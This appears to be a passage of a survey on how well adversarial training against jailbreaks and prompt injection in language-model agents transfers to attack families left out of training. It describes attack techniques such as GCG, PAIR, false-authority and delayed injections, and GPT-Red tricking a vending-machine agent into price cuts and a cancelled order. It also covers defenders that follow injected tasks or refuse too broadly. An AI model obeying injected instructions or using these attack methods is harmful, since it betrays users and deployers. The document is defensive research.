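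On a 100-class image dataset, the perceptually trained classifier was right on 32.5% of images under every one of the five withheld attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained on one of the five. On a smaller dataset, the best classifier trained on all the test attacks at once scored 21.4%, while the best perceptually trained classifier scored 27.8%, so training on every test attack doesn't necessarily give the highest achievable accuracy against them.

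The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the 100-class dataset, from 89.1% to 72.6%. Laidlaw and colleagues then attacked this classifier with their strongest perceptual attack, a slower and more thorough version of the one used in training, and its accuracy was 2.4%. Some of the robustness from training carried over to five withheld families, but the classifier had almost no resistance to a more thorough search of the space it had trained on.

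### Perturbing activations instead of text

The 2024 paper HarmBench found a similar problem in language models. It trained a chat model against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to append to a harmful request. The trained model resisted GCG and other gradient-based searches well, but it did much worse against attacks that looked less like its training data. In one of these, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose until the target complies.

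Latent adversarial training, also from 2024, avoids the choice of a text attack altogether. Split the model into lower layers $f_\theta$, which turn the text $x$ into activations, and upper layers $g_\theta$, which turn activations into a response. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations in between:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

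For a harmful request $x$, the desired response $y$ is a refusal. Each training step first uses gradients to find a $\delta$ that pushes the model towards complying, then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model to refuse despite it. Developers also train on harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This approach is attractive because every jailbreak, whatever its wording, has to act through the activations. Activations are also continuous, so gradient search works much better on them than on words. In interpretability research, many different jailbreaks appear to suppress the same internal direction, which tracks how harmful the request is. A model that refuses even when that direction is missing should therefore resist many families at once. The method's developers reported that it outperformed HarmBench's defender while using far less computing power.

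Latent training doesn't depend on a list of attacks, but its objective still has an attack set, which contains perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$ at the chosen layers. This set is hard to interpret because nobody knows which texts produce changes of that size, and some perturbations inside the limit may correspond to no text at all. A long role-play also adds tokens to the prompt, so it does more than slightly shift the activations of the original request.

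*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper, concerns defences that adjust a model's activations while it runs. Existing versions learn their adjustments from a fixed collection of jailbreaks and fail on unfamiliar ones. The paper's alternative simulates a jailbroken model's activations without using any known jailbreak strategy.

### Variety in the training attacks

If a developer does train on text attacks, the choice of attacks may matter more than their number. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) tested this using a dictionary of attack skills extracted from earlier jailbreak papers, an approach that He and colleagues later adapted to score novelty. Models were trained on combinations of these skills, and with the size of the training set held fixed, those trained on more skills better resisted jailbreaks published later. This is about as direct a test of coverage as the field has, because it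 separates the effect of more varied attacks from the effect of more training data. Splitting the attacks by date is also realistic, though a later attack may still rely on old techniques.

Automated attackers tend to produce many attacks with little variety. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a loop that trains an attacker and a defender with reinforcement learning. The attacker trains alone first so that the defender does not win too easily at the start, and then the two alternate every ten steps. The defender earns reward for withholding help on harmful requests and for giving useful answers to harmless ones.

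The paper reports two kinds of generalisation, one of which concerns the attacker. After training against GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter attacker that could use several turns of conversation broke three other models on between 82% and 93% of test goals. This means that the models share weaknesses, but it is not evidence that a defender trained against this attacker would resist other attackers.

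Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their hardened defender, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on four collections of attacks from other sources. The table gives attack success rates before training and after training against attackers of two sizes.

| Test collection | Before | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
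| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Training against the larger attacker cut the success rate by at least three-quarters on three of the collections, but by only 39% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender may never have trained on anything like DAN, because the attacker had come to use only a narrow set of framings. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choice varied did not fix this, and the researchers conclude that the reward should probably favour new strategies instead.

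The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it because no defender in the comparison trained against a more varied version of the same attacker. AdvGame, a rival loop, reduced the DAN rate to 10.3% on the same base model, so a narrow attacker and a hard test set are not the only possible explanations. The two loops also use different learning algorithms. Bullwinkel and colleagues withheld whole datasets without checking which techniques in them the attacker had already used, so some of the improvement on WildJailbreak could come from familiar techniques in new wording.

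### One family against three

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic recent result. Its defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that move information between words, and learns to turn each one's output up or down depending on the input. It trains on only 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with normal answers. This training uses no automated attacker, so the experiment tests transfer from a fixed set of examples, not from an adversarial training loop.

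Obidov and colleagues tested five open models on nine sets of harmful prompts. A defender trained on three attack families rejected 96.58% of the prompts on average, and one trained on a single family rejected 96.44%. The difference is about 15 prompts out of 10,575, which is far too small to be meaningful because the automated judge disagreed with a human on nearly 4% of the harmful examples in a check.

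Taken at face value, this would mean that coverage hardly matters. But the "one family" is plain harmful requests with no jailbreak technique at all, and the average covers all nine sets, including those the defenders trained on. The results for individual attacks are more informative. Averaged over the five models, the rejection rates were:

| Harmful training examples | Handwritten jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR |
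|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests only | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| GCG only | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| All three | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% |

Training on plain requests raised the rejection rate against GCG by 26.1 points, nearly as much as the 28.6 points gained by training on GCG itself, so $\tau_h$ is about 0.91. For handwritten jailbreaks, $\tau_h$ is about 0.89.

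The similarity between attack families still matters. PAIR writes its attacks in prose, and the failure rate against it was 7.7% after training on GCG's strings but only 1.5% after training on handwritten jailbreaks. Averaging over all the attacks hides this difference, because five of the six families that the three-family defender was not trained on are gradient-based searches like GCG, and only PAIR is clearly different.

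The defender trained on all three families (bottom row) did worse on handwritten jailbreaks than the defender trained without them. On DeepSeek, one of the models, the mixed defender's rate was 72.8%, compared with 93.2% for the other. Every defender had only 15 harmful examples, so the mixed one had five of each kind, but that doesn't explain why five handwritten jailbreaks should be worse than none. With 60 harmful examples, the mixed defender's rate on DeepSeek rose to 98.7%. Comparisons between mixtures of only 15 examples probably depend a lot on which examples are in them.

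The withheld families were also more familiar than they look, in two ways. Obidov and colleagues tuned the method's settings on a validation set that included GCG and handwritten jailbreaks, and used the same settings for the defender trained on plain requests. The five models had also been through their developers' safety training, as their starting rates show, and that training may have included jailbreaks. The experiment could therefore withhold a family only from the last 30 examples a model was trained on, not from its whole training history.

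### Attacks that respond to the defence

All the rates in that table are for static attacks. Obidov and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR against defended models. These models had trained only on plain requests, so the static and adaptive tests are comparable.

The defenders failed 5.3% of the time against the static versions of the two attacks and 14.8% of the time against the adaptive versions. On DeepSeek, the failure rate under GCG rose from 7.2% to 28.5%. The attack family and the training were the same in both cases, and only the attacker's ability to react changed.

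A static test of a withheld family measures whether old attacks of that kind still work on the new defender. Developers usually want to know whether someone using that technique could find an attack that works, so the static results in this section are best treated as upper estimates of robustness. The defence still helped against adapted attacks, with an average rejection rate of 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models.

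### Refusing everything

A chat model can resist unseen attacks by refusing every request. Obidov and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples as a baseline. It rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, almost exactly as many as AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.6% of harmless instructions. In the most extreme case, OpenChat trained with a lighter form of fine-tuning rejected 99.95% of attacks and answered 1.2% of harmless instructions.

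AttentionSwitch answered 97.7% of harmless instructions, so its transfer isn't an artefact of this kind. But it did refuse more often when a harmless question sounded dangerous, such as one about how to shoot a goal in football. The original models wrongly refused 8.6% of such questions, while the three-family defender refused 10.1% after 30 training examples and 13.0% after 120. With the same increase in data, the share of attacks it rejected rose from 96.6% to 99.1%. Some of the apparent improvement in coverage may come from a lower threshold for refusing.

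The same trade-off complicates comparisons between loops. AdvGame's defender beat AdvGRPO's on DAN and WildJailbreak, but it answered only 81.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, whereas AdvGRPO's answered 93.6% when trained against the larger attacker. On a different set of harmless look-alikes, AdvGame's answered 94.4% and AdvGRPO's 88.8%, so neither defender is consistently more cautious. A fair comparison would require adjusting both to the same refusal rate on harmless requests before measuring attack success.

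### Whether bigger models transfer better

There is little evidence that transfer improves with scale, so developers have little reason to expect the problem to shrink as models grow. Among the image classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested without adversarial training, a small network scored 12.8 on the withheld attacks and a much larger one scored 13.4. Training the larger one on about a billion images raised its score to 19.0. A method that needed fewer resources, training a mid-sized network on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, reached 23.2.

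The five language models in AttentionSwitch have 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on plain requests only, the 27-billion-parameter model rejected 98.1% of the harmful prompts and an 8-billion-parameter model rejected 98.7%. Two 7-billion-parameter models rejected about 93%, but they were also the weakest before this training. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size because the models come from different developers and had different safety training.

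The attacker's size may matter more. In AdvGRPO, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one produced a safer defender on all four collections. On DAN, however, the difference was 1.7 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 5.8 across repeated runs of the larger set-up. The stronger attacker seems to have helped where adversarial training was already working and done little for the family it was missing. A clean test of defender size would involve training several sizes of one model on the same attacks and comparing them on the same withheld family, at equal rates of refusing harmless requests.

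### Recognising the request or the disguise

A jailbreak combines a harmful request with a disguise. A defender that learns to spot the disguise will fail when the disguise changes, which is probably part of what happened to HarmBench's model. Learning to recognize the request itself gives the defender a chance against disguises it wasn't trained on. This would explain why training on plain requests, which contain no disguise to learn, transferred so well in AttentionSwitch.

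The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the harmless training examples were everyday instructions, which are very different from requests for dangerous help. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked on a harder case in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate questions from people defending their own systems. Jailbreaks, automated red-teaming attacks and very long prompts appeared only in the tests.

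Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because some designs average over the whole prompt. Fifty harmful tokens make up half of the average in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.5% in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, so that a short harmful passage still counts in full, and the probes did better on long prompts without training on any. In this case the shortfall on unseen inputs came from the defender's design, and adding more attack examples would have been an inefficient way to fix it.

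Broad generalisation also required varied training data, jailbreaks remained a partly open problem, and the techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Disguising a request changes the model's activations as well as the text, so a classifier that recognises the plain request from its activations can still miss the disguised version.

Recognising harmful requests helps even less against prompt injection, because a planted instruction can be identical to a request a user might make. High transfer between jailbreak families is therefore weak evidence about how well agents resist prompt injection.

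## Experiments that withhold attack families from agents

Because an agent facing indirect injection still has a legitimate task to finish, each result needs ASR and the rates of task completion with and without an attack. Even these three numbers leave something out. Suppose the agent emails Alice the summary and also sends her the attacker's phishing link. It has completed the task, and the attack has succeeded. If $U$ is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, the share $S$ in which it does so without also serving the attacker can lie anywhere in the range

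$$\max(0,\;U-\mathrm{ASR})\;\le\;S\;\le\;\min(U,\;1-\mathrm{ASR}).$$

Some researchers report $S$ directly. For those who don't, the range is sometimes narrow enough to settle a comparison.

The experiments in this section harden open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, which act as simulated agents in benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

### More attacks from the same two templates

He and colleagues ran a pilot in which adversarial training added a lot of data but very little coverage. They started with a training set of fixed injection templates for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and added attacks from RL-Hammer, the attacker from the 2025 paper *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. RL-Hammer earns a reward only when the agent completes both the injected task and the user's. The researchers rewrote the successful runs as safe demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on them.

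ASR fell on the attacks the model had trained on, but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on a withheld family of templates from the InjecAgent benchmark. The new training attacks had clustered on two similar templates, one posing as an important message from the user and the other adding guidance about the agent's tools, and the model learned to filter out those patterns. Training also reduced the share of tasks the model completed, from 61.9% to 49.5% when it was not under attack and from 44.5% to 40.8% under the withheld attacks.

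The rise in ASR amounts to 21 more successful attacks out of 420, so it is safer to conclude that training gave no protection against this family than that it did harm. The experiment also compares the model only before and after all of this training, so it can't separate the effects of RL-Hammer's attacks and the fixed templates.

Averaged over five withheld families, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. This drop may overstate transfer to unseen families, because the five include both of the templates that RL-Hammer had converged on, so the defender had in effect trained on two of the test families. An attacker that searches freely can bring a withheld family back into training, so researchers need to check the attacks it generates as well as the list it starts from.

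### Rewarding the attacker for variety

He et al. then gave the attacker a second reward, for injections that their dictionary of known strategies explained poorly. They trained the attacker with and without this reward, divided each run into phases of 50 training steps, and trained a fresh defender on each phase's attacks. They tested the defenders on ChatInject, a withheld family of attacks that forge the turn structure of a conversation.

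Without the variety reward, the attack success rate (ASR) on ChatInject rose from 20% against the first phase's defender to 25% against the last phase's. With the reward, ASR fell from 50% to 20%. A separate, fixed dictionary measured how familiar the attacks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Familiarity rose from 0.80 to 0.86 without the reward and fell from 0.78 to 0.66 with it.

The trends are consistent with variety helping. The rates themselves are less convincing, because the varied attacker's last phase produced a defender no better than the one from the success-only attacker's first phase. The two first phases had almost the same familiarity score, yet their defenders differed by 30 points, so something other than variety must have a large effect on these results. All four rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 or 40 cases. With 40 cases, the final gap between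 the two runs would be two cases.

### ReTA and its forty cases

The full method, ReTA, has two stages. In the first, an attacker trains against a frozen, undefended copy of the model. It starts from six weak templates that succeeded between 6% and 17% of the time, and it is rewarded for successful and varied attacks. Every attack that works goes into a training set.

In the second stage, the defender learns to answer two questions before each tool call: whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the planned call follows from the user's request alone. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ignoring the injected task, completing the user's task, and answering those questions soundly, as judged by another language model. This loop runs only once and never uses the attacker against the hardened defender, so it cannot find weaknesses that remain after training.

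Training used shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, and testing used AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. He and colleagues compared ReTA with several defences, including Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data. These are the results on Qwen3-4B:

| | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | ReTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, six adaptive attackers | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
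| Tasks completed under adaptive attack | 57.5% | 69.2% | 55.8% |
| ASR, five withheld template families | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 61.9% | 64.9% | 60.8% |

The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, because each test requires a long search against the defence. ReTA's 2.9% comes from 7 successes in 240 runs. The most effective attack against it, an evolutionary method called Genetic Search, succeeded in 3 of 40 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be between 2% and 20%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the other model tested, attacks succeeded in 9 of 240 runs against ReTA and 12 against Meta-SecAlign, too small a difference to rank the two defences.

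Another problem is that the researchers selected cases in which at least one of the six weak templates had already worked against the undefended model, so trying all six in turn would have broken all 40. The adaptive attackers averaged a 32.1% success rate on the same cases against undefended Qwen3-4B, and 14.2% against undefended Llama. These were not strong attackers, so their low success rate against a defended model is weak evidence about how better attackers would do.

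It is also hard to tell how much of ReTA's improvement comes from wider coverage. Reinforcement learning on fixed templates alone left ASR at 26.0% on the withheld families, and using the first stage's attacks instead lowered it to 4.2%. However, those attacks differed from the templates in origin and strength as well as variety. In a separate test, He and colleagues kept the pilot's supervised training and added the reasoning step, and ASR on the withheld families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. The two defenders with 4.2% ASR also both complete 51.2% of tasks under attack, and this double match suggests a copying error. If the figures are right, changing what the defender checks can help as much as changing the attacks it trains on.

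### Old defences against attackers that adapt

He and colleagues also tested seven existing defences, comparing the most successful fixed attack against each with the most successful adaptive one. The average ASR on Qwen3-4B was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama, it was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had looked nearly secure against fixed templates, including Meta-SecAlign.

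Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on all 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran only on the 40 vulnerable ones, so both the attacker and the difficulty of the test changed.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *CODEL*, although they rewrote the attacks by hand instead of adapting them automatically. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that each malicious request looked like a routine part of the job and was to be carried out only after several harmless steps. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the targeted tool the same. Successful attacks against Meta-SecAlign rose from 3 to 10 of the 48. Against TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's actions, they rose from 4 to 26. Both defences apparently relied on injections being abrupt.

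### Searching for attacks that the defender notices late

CoDeL, the loop that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, searches for these delayed attacks automatically. For each user task, it keeps a tree of possible attacks that branches first by when the injection appears, then by method, then by wording. The large language model GLM-5.2 proposes new branches. In each round, the loop tries 15 attacks per task and trains the defender on the outcomes, then repeats against the updated defender.

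To decide which branch $v$ below a point $u$ to explore, the search uses the score

$$\frac{s_v}{n_v}\,\bar\Lambda_v+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_u}{n_v}},$$

where $n_v$ and $n_u$ count visits, $s_v$ counts successes, and $\bar\Lambda_v$ is the average delay, scaled from 0 to 1, between the injection and the agent's first wrong step. The first term shrinks as the defender learns to resist that kind of attack. The second grows for branches that the search has neglected.

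Suppose the search has passed through $u$ 100 times. One branch succeeded in all 50 of its attempts, with an average delay of 0.3, and another failed in all 5. With the published setting of $C=1.414$, the successful branch scores 0.73 and the less-tried one scores 1.36, so the search chooses the less-tried one. This discourages mode collapse as long as branches with different labels are different methods. The language model writes the labels, and the search rejects only duplicates.

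Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. This drop was probably due at least partly to changes in the defender, because when Yang and colleagues repeated the search with the defender frozen, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

They also trained a defender against a frozen attacker that used only AgentDojo's fixed attacks. ASR during training fell to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, lower than in the full loop. On the test set, however, this defender had an ASR of 9.7%, compared with 4.2% for the full loop.

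To test the trained defender on unfamiliar attacks, Yang and colleagues ran it on two adaptive suites without retraining it. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and about 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign, the best of the other defences on both. The comparison covers only attack success, not how many user tasks the agent completed.

Neither AutoDojo nor ASPI clearly contains new attack families. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) sees only whether an injection worked, and it rewrites that injection while the surrounding benign text stays fixed. This produces new wordings and may also produce new techniques, since Damianakis and Psounis found 21 of their 34 techniques among AutoDojo's successes against another model. But CoDeL's search began with 20 handwritten seeds that already included false authority, forged tool results, urgency and invented errors,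 and it then added more methods. Nobody has compared CoDeL's techniques with AutoDojo's. ASPI tests agents that ask for clarification of ambiguous requests, so it may add an unfamiliar situation, but both suites build on AgentDojo, which also supplied CoDeL's training tasks. The results are good evidence that the defence survives rewording by an attacker it did not train against, but much weaker evidence that it survives techniques absent from its training.

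Yang and colleagues also built a test set, LatentDojo, from attacks found in the frozen-defender run. CoDeL had the lowest attack success rate on it, but the attacks came from the same search method used to train CoDeL.

### Keeping old opponents

A loop that trains only against the latest opponent can cycle through the same attacks. Suppose an attacker relies on false authority until the defender resists it, then switches to forged tool output. The defender's training data no longer contains false authority, so later updates can undo that resistance, and the attacker can then switch back. If the loop keeps copies of earlier attackers and includes them in training, the defender still loses reward when it forgets how to resist them.

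Keeping several defenders should help with mode collapse. An attacker facing one defender can earn full reward with a trick that exploits one quirk of that model. Against a mixture of defenders, the same trick works only some of the time, so the attacker can earn more reward by learning others. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against several defenders at once. However, saved opponents can bring back only techniques that some earlier attacker used.

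*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender, both starting from Qwen3.5-9B, and keeps past versions of each. The attacker can inject text at several points during one task and sees how the agent responded to earlier attempts. About a third of the defender's training matches that include an attack are against past attackers, and the attacker faces past defenders at a similar rate. The pool of past versions favours those with high average reward, so it preserves strong opponents but not necessarily varied ones.

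The researchers compared four versions of the loop, each from a single training run and tested on the same 1,187 cases:

| Past opponents in training | Successful attacks | User tasks completed safely | Trained attacker's ASR against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 614 | 57.4% |
| Attackers only | 332 | 619 | 58.2% |
| Defenders only | 327 | 625 | 63.1% |
| Both | 313 | 642 | 65.7% |

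The results are all in the expected direction, but the effect on the defender is small. Keeping past attackers, which was meant to prevent forgetting, stopped six more attacks. Keeping both past attackers and past defenders stopped 25 more, or about 2% of the cases. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether that exceeds the normal variation between runs.

Training against past defenders had a larger effect on the attacker, raising its success rate by nearly six points. This fits the idea that a mixture of defenders rewards tricks that work more widely. But Zhang and colleagues did not count techniques, so the attacker could also have become better at the same few tricks. They also did not test forgetting directly, which would require running early attackers against defenders trained with and without the pool to see whether old attacks start working again.

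### An attacker from outside the loop

Co-evolution produced nearly all of CoER's improvement against GPT-5.4, an attacker from outside the loop, but a later stage of training produced most of its improvement against CoER's own attacker. In that stage, the researchers ran their saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept runs in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task. They then fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 demonstrations, about 15% of which contained no triggered attack.

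| | Original model | After co-evolution | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, CoER's own attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| ASR, GPT-5.4 as attacker | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

The 0.2% figure was measured on new test cases, but the attacker came from the same training run that supplied the attacks for the demonstrations. The other row comes from AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once. CoER's training included some of AgentLAB's tasks and tools, but none of its types of attack goal.

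The two tests use different cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. In the last step, the demonstrations nearly eliminated attacks by CoER's own attacker but prevented only 16 more of GPT-5.4's 949 attacks. They transferred better to InjecAgent's fixed attacks, where ASR on the harder version fell from 17.4% to 2.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker built on the same base model as the defender may miss weaknesses that a different one would find. They also state that their fixed-template tests do not show that the defender generalises to withheld templates.

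In another test, the attacker trained further against the final defender, which was frozen. Its success rate never exceeded 0.6%, but this is limited evidence of robustness because the attacker started at 0.4% and so received almost no reward to learn from. Combining two attempts from each of four saved attackers broke 5.0% of the cases.

Co-evolution contributed to the final result. Fine-tuning the original model on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks gave an attack success rate of 15.0% against CoER's attacker. Collecting the demonstrations under the saved attackers instead lowered the rate to 6.0%, and also starting from the co-evolved defender lowered it to 0.3% in that comparison. But co-evolution alone gave 25.8%, well above the 15.0% from fixed-attack demonstrations, so the stronger models' demonstrations helped more than co-evolution did against this attacker.

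### The three loops side by side

The table uses the least familiar adaptive attackers that each group tested. Arrows run from the original model to the hardened one.

| | ReTA | CoDeL | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's size | 4 billion parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion |
| Withheld from training | All test suites; five template families, from the attacker's starting set only | Test instructions; the AutoDojo and ASPI attackers | Test cases; AgentLAB's goal types and attacker |
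| Did test attacks adapt? | Yes, on 40 cases | Yes | Yes, with at most one rewrite |
| ASR | 32.1% → 2.9% | 8.1% and 12.4% after training | 37.4% → 14.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 57.5% → 55.8% | 43.2% → 83.1%, on AgentDojo's attacks only | 59.4% → 82.8% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 61.9% → 60.8% | 63.2% → 77.9% | 77.9% → 80.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the loops because the models, cases and attackers all differ. The measures of task completion under attack differ too, because CoDeL's excludes runs in which the attack also succeeded, while the other two include them.

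Yang and colleagues retrained ReTA in their own set-up and measured an attack success rate of 10.2% on AgentDojo with Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues had reported 1.8% for withheld templates on the same base model. The retest doesn't refute the original result, because it used different data splits and judging methods and was run by the developers of a rival method. It does suggest that ReTA's robustness depends on the set-up used to train and test it.

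### What resistance costs in completed tasks

In 240 runs on Qwen3-4B, ReTA allowed 7 successful adaptive attacks and completed 134 user tasks. Meta-SecAlign allowed 30 and completed 166, so it must have completed at least 136 tasks without a successful attack. That is more than ReTA completed in total, so Meta-SecAlign did better on this test by that measure, despite an ASR four times as high. A developer might still prefer ReTA if a single successful attack could empty a bank account.

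He et al. found that ReTA sometimes failed by treating all outside data as unusable, even when the user's task depended on it. For example, an agent told to pay the amount on an invoice has to take that amount from the invoice. In other failures, the model correctly described the injected task as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. The reward covered the reasoning and the final outcome, but did not check that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

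CoDeL's reward makes the trade-off explicit. Safely advancing the user's task earns 3.2 points, serving an attacker costs 10.5, and stopping without doing anything costs 0.5. If the agent thinks an instruction is an attack with probability $p$, stopping is better when

$$3.2(1-p)-10.5\,p<-0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{3.7}{13.7}\approx 27\%.$$

Raising the penalty for serving an attacker by four points would lower this threshold to about 21%. Yang and colleagues rejected that setting because they expected it to encourage blanket refusal. Two developers could therefore train on identical attacks and get different attack success rates just because they chose different thresholds.

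Resistance to attacks and usefulness don't always conflict. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for making progress on the task, task completion without attacks fell from 77.9% to 57.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. An agent that keeps pursuing the user's task may be harder to distract.

Estimates of how much a trained defence reduces utility also vary between studies. He and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign completed 64.9% of tasks when not under attack, slightly more than the original Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B and measured 45.6%, well below that model's original 63.2%. Zhang and colleagues measured 13.4% for the released 8-billion-parameter version but did not test its base model, so that figure may reflect the base model or the test set-up more than the defence.

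The reported gains for CoDeL and CoER need similarly careful interpretation. Both loops train the defender on successful runs of ordinary tasks, which can improve its general skill and hide a loss caused by the defence. In a broader test with one official AgentDojo template and no attacks, CoER completed 80.9% of tasks, the same as the original model. Completion rose from 35% to 60% on shopping tasks but fell from 94% to 69% on banking tasks. The fall amounts to only four of the 16 banking tasks, but it would still matter to a bank deciding whether to deploy the agent.

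## What developers report from training production models

The training loops in the previous section hardened open models of at most 9 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker with more varied practice might cover more attacks. OpenAI has tried this at production scale with GPT-Red, an attacker it started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a new GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

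### What GPT-Red could see and change

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender against a draft attack. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original email, page or file that it will alter. After a trial run, it sometimes also receives a record of everything the defender did and the probabilities the defender assigned to each word. It can revise a draft many times or write a program that tries variants in bulk, and only the final submission earns a reward. In a test with an attacker that had no special training, revising drafts this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

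Few outside attackers would get that much feedback. In other respects, GPT-Red has less freedom than a real attacker. It can't change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. Programs and language models check each submission and reject those that break the rules, for instance by being too long or not matching the tool's output format. Without these checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by rewriting parts of the scenario that no outsider controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that can't happen.

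The checks can also remove attacks that do happen. In its jailbreak scenarios, OpenAI rejects anything that doesn't resemble a plausible user conversation. This presumably excludes the gibberish strings that gradient-based attacks such as GCG produce, although a real attacker could send them. A developer who uses this filter has to cover that family of attacks another way.

OpenAI built most of the scenarios by adding a place for an attack to tasks it already used to train its models' general skills. The scenarios cover web browsing, email and calendar services, arbitrary tool calls and coding, and some require the attacker to submit an image. The defender is trained on a wide range of tasks, but the number of attack techniques in its training depends on the attacker.

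### Several defenders at once

When Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They found that training against many defenders, especially ones that resist different attacks, pushed it to target each defender's weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight, where they did not always work.

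The researchers take this as evidence of diverse strategies, but the replay can't distinguish a new technique from a new version of an old one. Two attacks could both rely on false authority and still fail to transfer because their details suit different models. The researchers base their wider claim that GPT-Red's attacks are varied on reading the attacks. They don't report how many techniques the successful attacks used, so GPT-Red can't be compared with the attackers whose coverage other researchers have counted.

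Better evidence supports training both sides together. In controlled runs with a smaller GPT-5-series defender, OpenAI compared self-play with two attackers that did not learn, one of which could revise its drafts. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of the self-play attacker were also better at breaking almost every saved version of the defender, so they had not simply forgotten old attacks while learning new ones. Attackers trained without a learning opponent did worse against unfamiliar defenders and were more likely to end up using only a few strategies.

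According to the post that accompanied the paper, Wallace and colleagues finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 did not go through self-play with the finished attacker, so its training was closer to one large round of adversarial training than to a contest in which both sides keep adapting.

### What GPT-5.6 had not trained on

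GPT-Red was a strong attacker by the time OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public injection competition held in late 2025, compared with 13% for human contestants. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new product and offer it at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used the familiar technique of forging information to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

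Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on five kinds of withheld material for indirect injection.

| Withheld from GPT-5.6's training | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | Strength of the attack | Resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89%, across these three kinds of test |
| One dataset from each domain | Tasks and scenarios | As above |
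| All agentic coding | Type of work and tools | As above |
| Competition scenarios, with GPT-Red writing new attacks | Scenarios | ASR below 4%, averaged over attempts |
| Attacks by human competitors | Who wrote the attacks | No genuine successes |

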